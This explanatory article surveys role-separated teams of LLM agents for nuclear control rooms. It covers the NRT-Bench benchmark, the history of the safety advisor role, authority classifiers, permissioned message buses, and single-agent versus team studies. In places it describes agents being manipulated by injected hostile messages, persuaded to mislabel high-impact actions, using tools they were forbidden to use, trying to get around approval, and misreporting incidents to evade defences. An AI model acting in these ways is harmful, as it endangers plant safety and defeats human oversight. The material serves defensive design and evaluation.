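# Role-separated teams of LLM agents in safety-critical operation: operators, a safety advisor and a shared message bus

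## What is a role-separated team of LLM agents, and why give it a safety advisor?

A role-separated team of LLM agents is a group of AI programs that work on the same task with different duties, information and permissions. An *LLM agent* is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, running in a loop. It reads messages and data, and it can send messages or call tools, for instance to look up a reading or close a valve. A *role* is the set of duties and permissions that the designer gives to one agent, partly through written instructions and partly through software that limits what the agent can do.

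Researchers have started to propose role-separated teams of LLM agents for nuclear power stations and other hazardous plants, where human crews have divided the work among named roles for decades. Some designs include *operator agents*, which may propose or carry out actions on the plant, and a *safety advisor*, which reviews the operators' decisions but does not operate the plant.

One scenario in *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows how these parts should fit together. The benchmark simulates the control room of a pressurised-water reactor, in which a closed circuit of hot water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. In the scenario, a small leak opens in that circuit 30 time steps into the run. Pressure starts at 15.5 megapascals and sets off an alarm when it drops below 15.1, and more alarms for pressure and water level follow. The simulator classes the plant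 as abnormal within the first 50 steps and as being in an emergency soon afterwards. By about step 80, it rates the circuit's integrity as degraded. By then, the crew should have turned to the emergency procedure for restoring lost water and authorised safety injection, which pumps in a reserve supply.

Suppose the agent acting as reactor operator proposes to start the injection at once. A senior operator makes the final decision, weighing the proposal against the procedure and the other agents' reports. The advisor reads the same pressures and temperatures but controls no equipment. It may agree, or it may object that the readings do not yet support the step. Now suppose the reactor operator mistakes the falling pressure for an instrument fault and proposes to wait. The advisor then helps only if it reads the gauges correctly and the senior operator acts on its report.

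### The five roles in the simulated crew

The team that Lee and colleagues simulate has five members. The *senior reactor operator* has final command authority. The *reactor operator* runs the primary side of the plant (the reactor and the water circuit that cools it), and the *turbine operator* runs the secondary side, where steam drives the turbine and condenses back to water. The *field operator*, called the auxiliary field operator in the paper, may take only low-impact actions out in the plant. The *safety technical advisor* independently reviews the others' decisions.

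The experimenters can set how much authority the advisor has. In the weakest setting, *advisory-only*, it can report its view but cannot stop anything. With an *overridable veto*, it can block an action unless the senior operator documents a reason for going ahead. With a *binding veto*, its block is final. The experimenters can also remove the advisor altogether. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues ran half of the test conditions with no advisor and half with an advisory-only one. They report no results for either veto setting.

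All five agents communicate over a *message bus*, a shared channel that carries and logs every message. Each message has a type, such as a report, a query, an approval or a veto. Ordinary program code, outside the agents' control, grades each proposed action by its possible impact and holds the higher-impact ones until a simulated human approver accepts them.

The simulator tracks six *critical safety functions*, conditions whose loss makes the plant unsafe: control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core, a working outlet for that heat, an intact cooling circuit, an intact containment building, and control of radioactivity. At every time step it computes whether each is intact, degraded or lost, and the run stops as soon as one is lost. A run is therefore judged by the state of the simulated plant, not by how well the crew discusses the problem.

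Lee and colleagues use five agents instead of one because safe operation of real plants depends on division of labour, a chain of command and independent review, and an experiment that gives all of these functions to one assistant cannot show how a team goes wrong. Hildebrandt (2026) gives a design reason in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, arguing that several agents can each watch one thing. One follows the alarms while another compares the procedure with the plant's readings, so each has less text to take in. Hildebrandt also notes the drawback that somebody has to combine the agents' outputs into a single usable picture. This is difficult because an agent works from a snapshot of the situation taken when it starts to answer. It will miss an alarm that arrives while it is writing its reply unless the surrounding software interrupts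 it. Two agents in the same conversation may have different pictures of the plant without any sign of disagreement between them.

### Where the advisor comes from

The human model for the safety advisor is the *shift technical advisor* in American nuclear control rooms. The post dates from the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, when a reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted. That July, a task force of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its first recommendations in NUREG-0578. It concluded that the most important lesson was the need for more reliable operation. It traced some of the operators' errors in part to poor coordination between the engineers who analyzed accidents, the writing of emergency procedures and the training of crews. Plant owners and reactor manufacturers had not fully used their analytical skills for either the procedures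 or the training.

As one remedy, the task force recommended that every nuclear plant have on each shift a person with a degree, or equivalent, in science or engineering and specific training in accident analysis and how the plant responds to abnormal events. This person would serve "in an advisory capacity to shift supervisors". Their ordinary duties would cover the engineering side of safe operation, including reviewing operating experience.

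The NRC (1979) restated the advisor's purpose later that year in a letter to plant owners (Generic Letter 79-40), after comments from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts. The NRC wanted people on site with engineering competence to assess accidents as they happened and to assess operating experience. It considered the advisor the preferable short-term way to provide both functions, but owners could propose others. NUREG-0737 later clarified the requirement under item I.A.1.1. In its summary of that item, *Task I.A*, the NRC explained that complex transients (departures from steady running) "place high demands on the operators in the control room" and that it wanted more capable crews.

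The case for an advisor in these texts rests mainly on knowledge, because a crew should include someone who understands what the plant does once it has left its normal state. Within a few years, when the NRC considered letting one person serve as both senior operator and advisor, people disputed whether the advisor also had to be independent of the operators. A reply from the NRC (1984) to the chairman of the advisory committee records the committee's worry that an advisor in the double role would lose an independent, "diverse" perspective. But in another letter in the NRC's files, the committee endorsed combining the roles, as it had in December 1982, although it observed that a proposed rule moved away from an advisor independent of the operations staff.

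The NRC's *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1986) allowed a plant to either combine the two jobs or keep a separate advisor. The NRC encouraged combining them, with the eventual goal that the shift supervisor would fill both roles. It accepted that some plants would prefer a dedicated advisor, and urged those plants to have the advisor rotate with a shift, review the logs, take part in handovers and keep up with the state of the plant. An engineer who stays outside the crew's daily work may see what the crew misses, but may not know which pump is out for maintenance. The NRC's advice looks like an attempt to limit that second problem.

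There were two reasons for having a human advisor, and only one carries over easily to LLM agents. The advisor had training that the operators might lack, and also a separate perspective, which the advisory committee wanted to protect in 1984 and the NRC was willing to give up two years later. In NRT-Bench the same language model plays all five roles in any given run, so the advisor has no engineering education that the reactor operator lacks. It does have the equivalent of a separate perspective, because it has different instructions, no action of its own to defend, and the task of looking for faults. A designer could restore some of the knowledge advantage by running the advisor on a different model or giving it reference material that the operators do not see.

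### Operating a plant and supporting the people who operate it

In NRT-Bench, the agents make up the crew of a simulated nuclear plant. When an agent adjusts a system, the plant changes unless a check stops the command. In most other nuclear proposals, agents read plant data and advise human operators, who control the plant.

Hildebrandt, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, describes a "workroom" of LLM agents that runs alongside the ordinary control room. The agents may query plant data but not change anything. They also receive alarm summaries, procedures and, where the plant permits it, transcripts of the human crew's speech. The roles include a coordinator who keeps the overall picture, an alarm monitor, an agent that finds the relevant procedure, and an adversarial safety reviewer. The reviewer, the role most similar to the safety advisor, must challenge unsupported claims,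 out-of-date readings and conclusions that the others have reached too early. Its instructions also forbid it to dominate the conversation or raise an alarm without evidence.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University, divides the support differently. One agent matches the written procedure to the screens the operator must use. A second simulates the operator's thinking to predict where confusion or overload will occur, and a third uses a language model to help estimate the probability of human error. Their assessments feed into a "safety gate". If the estimated risk exceeds a set threshold, the gate restricts what the system may do on its own and requires a human to approve the suggestion. The reviewing part of this team therefore monitors the human operator as well as the software, so its job doesn't quite match that of the simulated advisor in NRT-Bench or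 the post created in 1979.

Operators can get support from a single language model rather than a team. For example, a co-pilot from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute uses one language model to coordinate a set of diagnostic tools and talk to the operator. As 최 (2026) explains in *Toward LLM-Based Operational Support for NPP Transient Scenarios*, the co-pilot can only make recommendations because the system gives it no way to control equipment. 최 trained four language models on simulated data from nine kinds of abnormal event. On average, they named the right fault in 96.7% of test cases, though 최 cautions that more scenarios are needed for statistical confidence. The fastest model took 11.5 seconds to answer and the slowest took 136. Because the models might still invent content, the co-pilot compares the language model's diagnosis with that of a separate neural network and alerts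 the operator when the two differ.

Errors reach the plant differently in each use. With operator agents, a wrong decision becomes a wrong action unless another agent or a piece of code stops it. With supporting agents, it becomes bad advice that a licensed human still has to accept. This human review is a real safeguard, but it has limits. Hildebrandt warns that if the agents produce more than people can inspect, supervision turns into a poor monitoring job. Because of these differences, a result from one use does not transfer directly to the other. For example, an advisor that rescues a crew of agents might mostly give a human crew more to read.

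The evidence from 2026 on what plants actually use is thin. NRT-Bench runs on an abstract text simulator with 14 process variables, and Lee and colleagues caution that its results are about teams under hostile messages, not reactor physics. Xiao and colleagues tested their system on a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, and 최 also worked with simulated data. According to Hildebrandt, most practical deployments of LLM agents for operational support in safety-critical fields still consist of a single assistant, or of one agent that hands out subtasks behind the scenes, but he gives no figures. The step closest to an operating plant is commercial. 최 reports that Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors, has signed a contract with Naver Cloud to start building a language model specialised for nuclear power. 최 also notes that South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since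 22 January 2026, places nuclear uses in its "high-impact" class, which legally requires proof of reliability and transparency. None of these sources establishes what software control rooms run today or documents a role-separated team working in one.

### Two open questions

Dividing the work may let each agent attend more closely to its own gauges, but each agent then learns most of what it knows about the rest of the plant from other agents' messages. If the turbine operator misreports a valve as open, the senior operator may make a decision that looks correct but rests on the error, and the agents that act on that decision won't have the original reading to check it against.

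The other uncertainty is whether the advisor adds anything. If its mistakes are unrelated to the operators', it will catch some of theirs even when it is no more capable than they are. But if the same false alarm or gap in training misleads both, its approval is weak evidence that a decision is safe, and may do harm by making a bad decision look properly checked. *Dependence* is how much more likely the advisor is to miss an error because the operators have made it. High dependence produces an *echo*, in which the advisor approves the operators' mistakes. Experimenters can look for an echo in the five-role simulation by running the crew with and without the advisor and counting how often the plant loses a safety function in each case.

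## How do the roles, the message bus and the limits on messages work?

Suppose the reactor operator in the leak scenario above decides to start safety injection. It cannot start the pumps directly, so it publishes an *action* message on the bus, naming the system and the requested change. Lee and colleagues list six other message types: *report*, *query*, *escalation*, *approval*, *veto* and *override*. An action goes through several stages of ordinary program code, most of which can stop it, before anything in the plant changes.

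### From message to plant

The action goes first to a *classifier*, here a fixed lookup table without a language model. Its inputs are the kind of action, whether the target is a safety system, and the current mode of the plant. Seven of the simulated plant's eleven named systems are safety systems, including reactor protection, safety injection and the emergency diesel generators. The other four are the main feedwater, the main steam system, the turbine-generator and the condenser. The classifier rejects any message that names no system.

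The plant is in normal mode when all six critical safety functions are intact and none of the protected alarms, which nobody may suppress, is active. A degraded function or a lesser alarm puts the plant in abnormal mode. A lost function, or an alarm at the level of an automatic reactor shutdown, puts it in emergency mode. The simulator recomputes the mode at every time step and broadcasts it to the agents.

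From these facts the classifier derives an *authority class*, the level of permission the action needs. The classes run from L1 to L5, with a half-step at L2.5 for suppressing some alarms. A separate result, DENY, rejects the action outright. For actions aimed at safety systems, part of the table looks like this:

| Kind of action | Normal | Abnormal | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor or report | L1 | L1 | L1 |
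| Acknowledge an alarm | L2 | L2 | L2 |
| Minor adjustment | L2 | L3 | L4 |
| Major adjustment | L3 | L4 | L4 |
| Start an emergency safety feature, such as safety injection | L4 | L4 | L4 |
| Bypass a safety system | DENY | DENY | DENY |
| Override the advisor's veto | L5 | L5 | L5 |

Starting safety injection therefore needs L4 in any mode. For adjustments, the requirement rises as the plant's condition worsens, so a minor change that needs L2 in normal operation needs L4 in an emergency. Adjustments to the other four systems need one class lower, except that a major one in an emergency also needs L4. This makes hasty changes harder when they could do the most damage, but it also requires more checks when the crew has the least time. Lee and colleagues use the same table in all their experiments, so the results can't show whether the scale is too strict.

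The next stage is a set of checks, or *guardrails*, that the experimenters can switch on or off. With all of them on, the software first checks the signature on any message from outside the crew. It then checks whether the sender's role may order an action of this class, whether two people have agreed to the action if its class is high, and whether the message cites a procedure. Anyone who escalates a matter as urgent has to disclose more about it. Further layers stop agents from editing the procedures, give the advisor's veto its own channel, lock the protected alarms and safety bypasses, and limit how many messages one sender can post. The lock comes after the veto channel so that it still holds if the senior operator overrides the advisor.

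The check that connects roles to authority classes is one of these optional layers. It tests whether the sender is the right agent to give an order. With the guardrails off, this check doesn't run, though the classifier still marks the injection order as L4. Lee and colleagues describe each role's powers only in general terms and publish no table of which role may send which type of message, so it is hard to tell how much of the division of labour the code enforces and how much depends on the agents' instructions.

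A higher-impact action that gets this far still has to wait for the simulated human approver, a console that follows fixed rules and doesn't imitate a person's judgement, fatigue or delay. Lee and colleagues included it to see whether the agents would send such actions for approval, justify them properly, or try to get around the requirement.

Once the console accepts the injection order, the simulator applies its effect to the plant's variables at the next time step. It then recomputes the six safety functions from the variables, alarms and equipment states, and the agents receive the plant's new state. Meanwhile, the software logs every published message, each agent's prompt and response, the authority class, the console's answer, snapshots of the plant and any change in a safety function. Entries can be added to the log but not changed, and checksums (short codes computed from the contents)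 reveal later tampering. If the run ends with a safety function lost, an investigator can trace the loss back to one message and see who approved what.

In the benchmark, attackers also cannot write to the bus or pose there as one of the five crew members. Their messages enter through four other channels, which represent an outsider, someone posing as an insider, a compromised supplier and a compromised auxiliary agent. An attacker can therefore harm the plant only by influencing what the crew's own agents do.

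### Why agents may not label their own actions

Lee and colleagues rule out the simpler design of letting each agent state the authority class of its own action, because an attacker could then persuade an operator to label a high-impact action as routine. The classifier can't be persuaded this way because it does not process the wording of the request, and the three facts it uses are not changed by urgency, a claimed rank or a good argument.

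The same rule also helps when there is no attack. An operator that is wrong about the plant will probably also be wrong about how serious its own action is, so its label would be least reliable when it matters most. The lookup table avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the operator's judgment.

The classifier can determine that a major adjustment to the safety injection system needs L4, but not whether the adjustment is a good idea. It also grades only what agents submit as actions. If the reactor operator mistakes the falling pressure for an instrument fault and the crew decides to wait, the leak continues and the classifier has no action to grade.

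Lee and colleagues suggest, as a plausible mechanism, that something related happened with one of their models, where a larger share of the harmful turns consisted of unstructured prose that never reached the classifier. This is a little puzzling, since every action that changes the plant is supposed to receive a class. The prose may have caused harm indirectly, by persuading other agents or by delaying a response that the plant needed.

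### How much power the advisor has

The advisor's setting determines what happens if it objects to the injection order. Lee and colleagues label the four settings A0 (no advisor), A1 (advisory-only), A2 (overridable veto) and A3 (binding veto). In A1, the senior operator may ignore the objection. In A2, the authority table puts overriding the veto at L5, a higher level than even starting an emergency safety feature.

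An advisor with a binding veto can cause an accident as well as prevent one. Blocking a bad request to shut off cooling protects the plant, but blocking safety injection during a real leak lets the plant keep losing water. If the veto can be overridden, the senior operator can overrule a mistaken advisor, but can also overrule one that is right.

It is unclear whether the advisor could block requests when Lee and colleagues combined the full set of guardrails with the advisory-only mode. The full set includes a veto channel for the advisor, but in advisory-only mode the advisor supposedly has no veto. When they discuss the logs, they mention an advisor that "vetoes" requests in this combination, but it may have stopped those requests or only advised against them. This matters for the results covered later, because a strong effect would mean something different if the advisor could only give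 advice.

### Rights in code and rights in a prompt

A designer can limit an agent by writing "you may not operate safety systems" in its instructions, or by building software that refuses to pass on commands to those systems. Only the software limit still works when the agent misreads or ignores its instructions. Most existing teams rely on the weaker kind of limit, according to *ATC* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' messages against their roles. Designers usually define a role through prompts, the order of work or the agent's memory, and rarely check each message against it.

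*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared prompt instructions with a tool filter under hostile conditions. When three language models could see tools they were not authorised to use, they chose them in 48 to 68% of test scenarios, even with explicit instructions not to. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rate to between 4 and 37%, depending on the model. A filter between the models and the tools hid the forbidden ones, which makes the rate zero by design.

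*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, traces such designs to two old principles of computer security. *Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs for its work. *Complete mediation* means checking every attempt to use a permission. In a control room that followed both, the turbine operator would have no permission to command the reactor, and the system would check every command the operator sends, including repeated ones.

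In *LogAct* (2026), Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues at Meta built both principles into a message bus. The bus is a shared log where every entry has a type, such as an intention, a vote or a result, and each program may add or read only the types it has permission for. The program that runs the language model writes each proposed action to the log as an intention. Other programs, the *voters*, read the intention and add their votes. A *decider* counts the votes and writes either "commit" or "abort", and an *executor* carries out the action only after it finds a commit. A voter with permission to add only votes can vote wrongly, but it can't carry out the action itself.

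The voters may be fixed rules or language models, and the administrators set how many votes a commit needs. This setting works much like the advisor's modes. If a commit needs no votes, a language-model voter can comment on it but can't block it. If it needs a yes from both a fixed rule and a language model, either one has a binding veto. Balakrishnan and colleagues offer firm guarantees only for well-defined properties that fixed rules can check, and they warn that a language-model voter won't always catch an unsafe action. Their design mainly concerns a single agent divided into parts, although separate agents can leave mail on each other's logs.

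#### AOI: separate agents for looking and changing

*AOI*, a system for repairing faults in cloud computing services, applies the same idea to a team. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, wanted agents to investigate a failing service freely without making it worse. They divided the work among four agents:

| Agent | What it does | What it may do to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Plans the investigation and decides what to do next | Nothing; it cannot run commands |
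| Probe | Looks up logs and the state of components | Run read-only commands |
| Executor | Carries out repairs | Run commands that match an approved list of 47 patterns |
| Compressor | Shortens the output for the Observer | Nothing; it only processes text |

In one recorded repair, a service had lost a definition it needed to find its data storage, so its databases could not start and other components kept crashing. The Observer asked the Probe to list the failing components and then to check their requests for storage. The Observer sent in the Executor only after these checks revealed the missing definition. The Executor restored it, cleared the stuck requests and restarted the service. The Probe then confirmed that all twelve components were running. The repair took 13 rounds and about 19 minutes.

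On 86 test incidents, AOI solved 58.1% with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. An earlier team of agents called STRATUS solved 43.0% with the same model, and a single agent solved 14.7%. On the 13 incidents that required a repair, AOI succeeded in seven and STRATUS in three. Yang and colleagues credit much of the gain to separating permission to look from permission to make changes, because the agents could explore without risk and had to gather evidence before acting. They may be right, but AOI also compresses its evidence and handles memory differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the permissions.

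AOI has no equivalent of the safety advisor. The approved list limits which commands the Executor can run, but no other agent reviews the Observer's diagnosis. According to the paper's main text, the Observer sees only the Compressor's shortened output, so it cannot notice a detail that the Compressor left out. An appendix contradicts this by describing the Observer as seeing raw evidence when it decides. A nuclear designer copying the scheme would have to decide whether the operator can see the original gauge readings, because an operator who can see them could catch a bad summary.

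#### What permissions leave open

Code can enforce a rule only if an agent's behaviour shows whether the agent has broken it. *ATC* takes this idea from earlier work on computer security. Software can enforce "Only the senior operator may send an override" because it can check the sender and type of each message. It can't enforce "The advisor must form its own view", because an independent approval and a careless one may use the same words. The separate perspective an advisor is supposed to bring therefore has to come from something other than its message rights.

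An agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), several agents worked on shared computer systems under competitive pressure, each with far broader permissions than its task required. Kanchi tested two defences meant to keep the agents within their tasks. Neither detected that an agent could set another back by misreporting the severity of its own incident. The equivalent in a control room would be a turbine operator that reports a closed valve as open. It is allowed to send that report, and the bus will deliver it.

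### Older designs for shared messages

Most of these parts are older than language models. In *blackboard systems*, which researchers developed in the 1970s for tasks such as recognising speech, several specialist programs worked on one problem by reading from and writing to a shared data store. One program might propose a word and another might reject it because it didn't fit the sentence. The programs didn't need direct connections to each other, so a designer could add or replace one without rebuilding the rest.

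Typed messages became common in the 1990s. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) required each program to declare the purpose of its message, such as asking a question or stating a fact. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later defined a similar language with types such as "inform", "request" and "propose". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives almost the same list as a template for messages between LLM agents. In these languages, the type mainly helps the receiver interpret a message. On a bus with message rights, the software can also use the type to decide whether the sender may send the message.

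Some current systems reuse whole conversation patterns from that period. *CoordX Types* (2026) describes LLM-X, an exchange for personal LLM agents that uses the Contract Net, an older scheme in which one agent announces a task, others make offers and the first accepts or rejects them. A gateway checks each message's format and its sender's credentials, and limits how fast messages arrive.

In an early industrial design from the University of Stuttgart, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) connected LLM agents to a small physical production line through a shared event log (*Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*). Each entry records its source, the time and what happened, such as a sensor detecting a workpiece on a conveyor. A manager agent breaks a user's request into tasks, and operator agents carry them out by calling the functions of their own machines. Each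 agent subscribes only to events relevant to its role, which keeps its prompt short.

An agent's subscriptions limit what it reads, and its message rights limit what it sends. A subscription can filter out irrelevant events, but it can also hide an event that would have changed the agent's decision.

Xia and colleagues tested individual decisions on 100 recorded situations. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tried, chose the correct command in every situation the written procedure covered but in only 41% of the unexpected ones. Further training on the same dataset raised the second figure to 100%, though a score on situations the model has already practised is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. The researchers concluded that a model with less than perfect accuracy was not reliable enough to control the line directly, but could propose actions for a human to approve. Models have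 improved a great deal since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but the gap between routine and unexpected events is still relevant to a nuclear crew, whose written procedures may not fit every accident.

### When permitted messages still cause trouble

A team can follow every permission rule and still coordinate badly. Hildebrandt lists the ways a conversation among agents can go wrong and pairs each with controls. His paper is a design argument based on research into conversation, teamwork and automation, and reports no experiment. Although his agents only support human operators, many of the same problems could arise in a crew of operator agents.

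A *response pile-up* happens when every agent receives the same message and they all answer at once. If a pressure alarm goes to the whole team, four agents may each write an analysis before seeing the other three. Hildebrandt's remedy is *directed addressing*, which controls who receives each message. The coordinator sends the alarm only to the alarm monitor, and the other agents stay quiet until needed. Broadcasting is still useful when the team wants several independent ideas and can tolerate the repetition.

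In an *echo loop*, agents keep replying to each other's messages when there is no new need to. (This is a message traffic problem, separate from the echo in which an advisor approves the operators' mistakes.) The loop wastes computing time and can make an important message hard to find. A *turn budget* limits how many times the agents may speak, and a human can pause the room. Hildebrandt also proposes *pass messages*, in which an agent says that it has nothing to add and gives the reason, such as having no new information or the question falling outside its role. The software can log the pass without sending it to the other agents, so that it doesn't prompt more replies.

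Pass messages would be especially useful for a safety advisor, but the seven message types in NRT-Bench do not include one. If the advisor sends nothing about the injection order, it may have checked the order and found no problem, or it may have failed to respond in time. Hildebrandt warns that a team can mistake an agent's silence for agreement. He wants the system to display each agent's status, its delay and the time of the information it last received. The team could then treat a pass from a reviewer that has checked the evidence as a weak sign of safety, without treating a timeout as one.

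*False consensus* arises when agents adopt each other's way of describing a situation before the evidence justifies it. Hildebrandt would counter it with an adversarial reviewer, tables that match each claim with its evidence, and a field in which agents state their uncertainty. False consensus is probably the hardest of the problems to control with code. A program can check that a claim cites a pressure reading, but deciding whether the reading supports the claim often takes judgement, and the reviewer that supplies it is another language model.

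An agent works from a snapshot, so its answer may be out of date when it arrives. Hildebrandt calls this a *stale-context answer*. He would put a time and a source on every reading, check how old the information is before anyone relies on it, and cancel answers that events have made obsolete. Suppose the advisor starts its review when the pressure is 15.0 megapascals and the pressure then falls sharply. Its advice to wait might have been sensible when the review began but dangerous by the time it finished. With a timestamp, the senior operator can at least see which state of the plant the advice was based on.

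Hildebrandt suggests *scoped rooms* to keep each agent's reading manageable. These are separate channels with their own purpose, members and permissions. Procedure specialists can discuss details in one room while a coordinator in another receives only a short summary. *Multi-Agent Patterns*, a catalogue of ten ways to organise LLM agents, includes a similar arrangement called the "Shared Room", in which agents work at the same time with separate information and a human takes part. The catalogue rates it the best match for a nuclear control room and the least developed in the literature.

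Agents in separate rooms can work from conflicting information. Those in the procedure room may assume that a pump is available after those in the alarm room have established that it isn't. Each discussion makes sense by itself, but the resulting plan can't work. Hildebrandt therefore adds regular turns in which the agents compare their understanding of the plant's state. Their summaries should include disagreements and open questions, because an objection left out may later turn out to matter.

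The last problem in his list is *authority collision*, in which several agents give conflicting recommendations. The controls are clear role boundaries, a ranking of sources, rules for escalation and a human who owns the decision. Hildebrandt also argues that the rights to speak, to claim expertise, to summarise and to recommend should be separable. For example, an alarm monitor is a good authority on the alarm list it has just retrieved but has no special insight into what caused the alarms. He considers a role prompt too weak to maintain such boundaries without support from delivery rules, tool permissions and evidence that humans can inspect.

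These controls all add work, with more messages, more summaries and more settings to get right. Hildebrandt calls this extra work a "coordination tax". He thinks it is justified only where the task really divides into separate parts, such as parallel streams of information, competing explanations or long-term monitoring. For simple questions, he considers a single agent with good tools easier to validate and easier for people to supervise.

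## Does splitting the work among roles improve coordination?

Whether the benefits of using a team of agents outweigh the overhead of coordinating them depends mostly on the task. Teams tend to outperform a single agent when several agents can work on different parts of the task at once, and to do worse when each step depends on the one before. Running a reactor involves both kinds of work.

### Restarting a simulated reactor

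*Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, by Cha, Kim and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (2026), reports the comparison closest to a control room. The agents operated a training simulator of a small pressurised-water reactor with an electrical output of 45 megawatts. They had to follow a written procedure of 26 steps and 66 actions to shut the reactor down, restart it and return it to full power. This included withdrawing control rods, diluting the boron in the coolant until the nuclear reaction could sustain itself, raising the power and starting the turbine.

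In the single-agent design, one agent looked up the procedure, planned each action and sent the commands. In the team, a *planner* looked up the procedure and drafted the actions, a *leader* approved or rejected the draft, and an *executor* carried out the approved actions. Both designs used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers ran each design 100 times.

| Average over 100 runs | Single agent | Team of three |
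|---|---|---|
| Task completion rate | 66.12% | 78.46% |
| Tokens (word fragments) used | 76,830 | 121,540 |
| Cost | $0.21 | $0.33 |
| Time | 228 seconds | 220 seconds |
| Searches of the procedure | 61 | 12 |

The 12-point advantage is uncertain. Cha and colleagues define the completion rate as the percentage of runs that succeeded, but 100 pass-or-fail runs can't produce a rate of 78.46%. The rate may instead be the average share of the procedure that each run finished. They also give no confidence intervals. If each rate is roughly the share of 100 runs that succeeded, the 95% interval for the difference ranges from near zero to about 25 points.

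Most errors in both designs occurred from step 14 onwards, where the steps depend most on each other. As the single agent's conversation grew, it effectively lost track of requirements it had looked up earlier. The team's leader stopped some bad plans before they reached the simulator, but it sometimes rejected plan after plan until the team reached its limit on attempts and stalled. A stall mainly causes delay during a planned restart, but it would be dangerous during a leak.

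The test can't show which feature of the team helped. The team had divided roles, an approval step and a shared record that kept the procedure text available to every agent, and it used 58% more tokens. A single agent with the relevant page of the procedure always in view might have improved as much.

The paper's explanation for the similar running times is that the team saved time on searches. In slides with the same title as the paper, Cha (2026) instead attributes them to the agents working at the same time. This seems less likely, because the executor has to wait for the leader, and the leader for the planner.

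### Five designs on six kinds of task

A team that is allowed to use more tokens may do better because it does more work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove that advantage by giving every design the same tools, task instructions and total compute, so each member of a team had less compute than an agent working alone. The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, task and design. An earlier version, which Kim and Liu (2026) summarised under the same title for Google Research, covered 180. The nine models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

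The researchers compared a single agent with four teams that differed in *topology*, the pattern of who receives whose messages. In an *independent* team, three agents work without contact and the software joins their answers. A *centralised* team adds an orchestrator, which hands out subtasks and checks the results before combining them. The agents in a *decentralised* team debate over several rounds. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between the other agents. The nuclear crew in NRT-Bench probably resembles the hybrid most, because it has a senior operator in command and a bus that everyone uses.

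| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent (+2%) | Centralised (−19%) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid (−2%) | Independent (−15%) |
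| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid (−39%) | Independent (−70%) |

The changes in brackets are relative to the single agent's score. On financial analysis, for example, the single agent scored 34.9% and the centralised team scored 63.1%, an 81% gain. The average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3%, but individual changes included very large gains and losses.

The records of individual runs suggest why. To answer a question about a merger, a centralised team could send one agent to the news, another to the company's official filings and a third to the likely effects on operations. A single agent went through these sources in turn and didn't examine any of them in depth. The Minecraft tasks couldn't be usefully divided in this way. Building a certain kind of wall meant looking up the recipe, moving six blocks onto a grid and pressing "craft". The centralised team assigned one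 agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between them used up budget that the agents needed for thinking.

#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to their results to predict when a team would help. It makes the benefit of adding agents proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's score on the task, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that level, the equation predicts that adding agents will reduce performance, because there is less left to improve and exchanging messages still uses resources.

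They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics are weaker than that suggests. The 0.236 term is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105) in the analysis that accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The term that remains significant shows only that tasks on which a single agent scores well also tend to have higher scores in general. The bug-fixing and command-line tasks provide better support, since the threshold matched the outcome for 94% of 16 pairs of model and task.

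The equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations that the researchers held back from the fitting. They also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but only on web research. For all three, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would win, but another team won each time. The best teams still beat the single agents by 3 to 14 percentage points.

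By this rule, the reactor team should not have helped, because the restart procedure is sequential and the single agent's completion rate of 66% is well above the threshold. The team did help, most likely because Cha and colleagues didn't hold the token budget equal and their single agent kept losing the text it was supposed to follow, although chance may have contributed. A plant owner might reasonably prefer a comparison with unequal budgets, since a restart costs only 33 cents and the owner has no reason to give a team the same token budget as a single agent. Time is a tighter limit than money, especially in an accident.

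### Two measures of amplified error

The scaling study includes an *error amplification factor*, which compares a team's error rate with a single agent's:

*A* = *E*(team) / *E*(single agent)

Here *E* is the share of tasks that fail, so a factor above 1 means the team fails more often than a single agent. Kim and colleagues put this task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply slightly lower values for most designs. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, which gives a factor of 1.18. The same calculation gives 1.03 for hybrid, 1.01 for centralised and 0.98 for decentralised teams.

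The much larger figures come from a different measure, which estimates from the agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams score 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8, hybrid teams 5.1 and centralised teams 4.4. The 17.2 doesn't mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already fails more than half the time.

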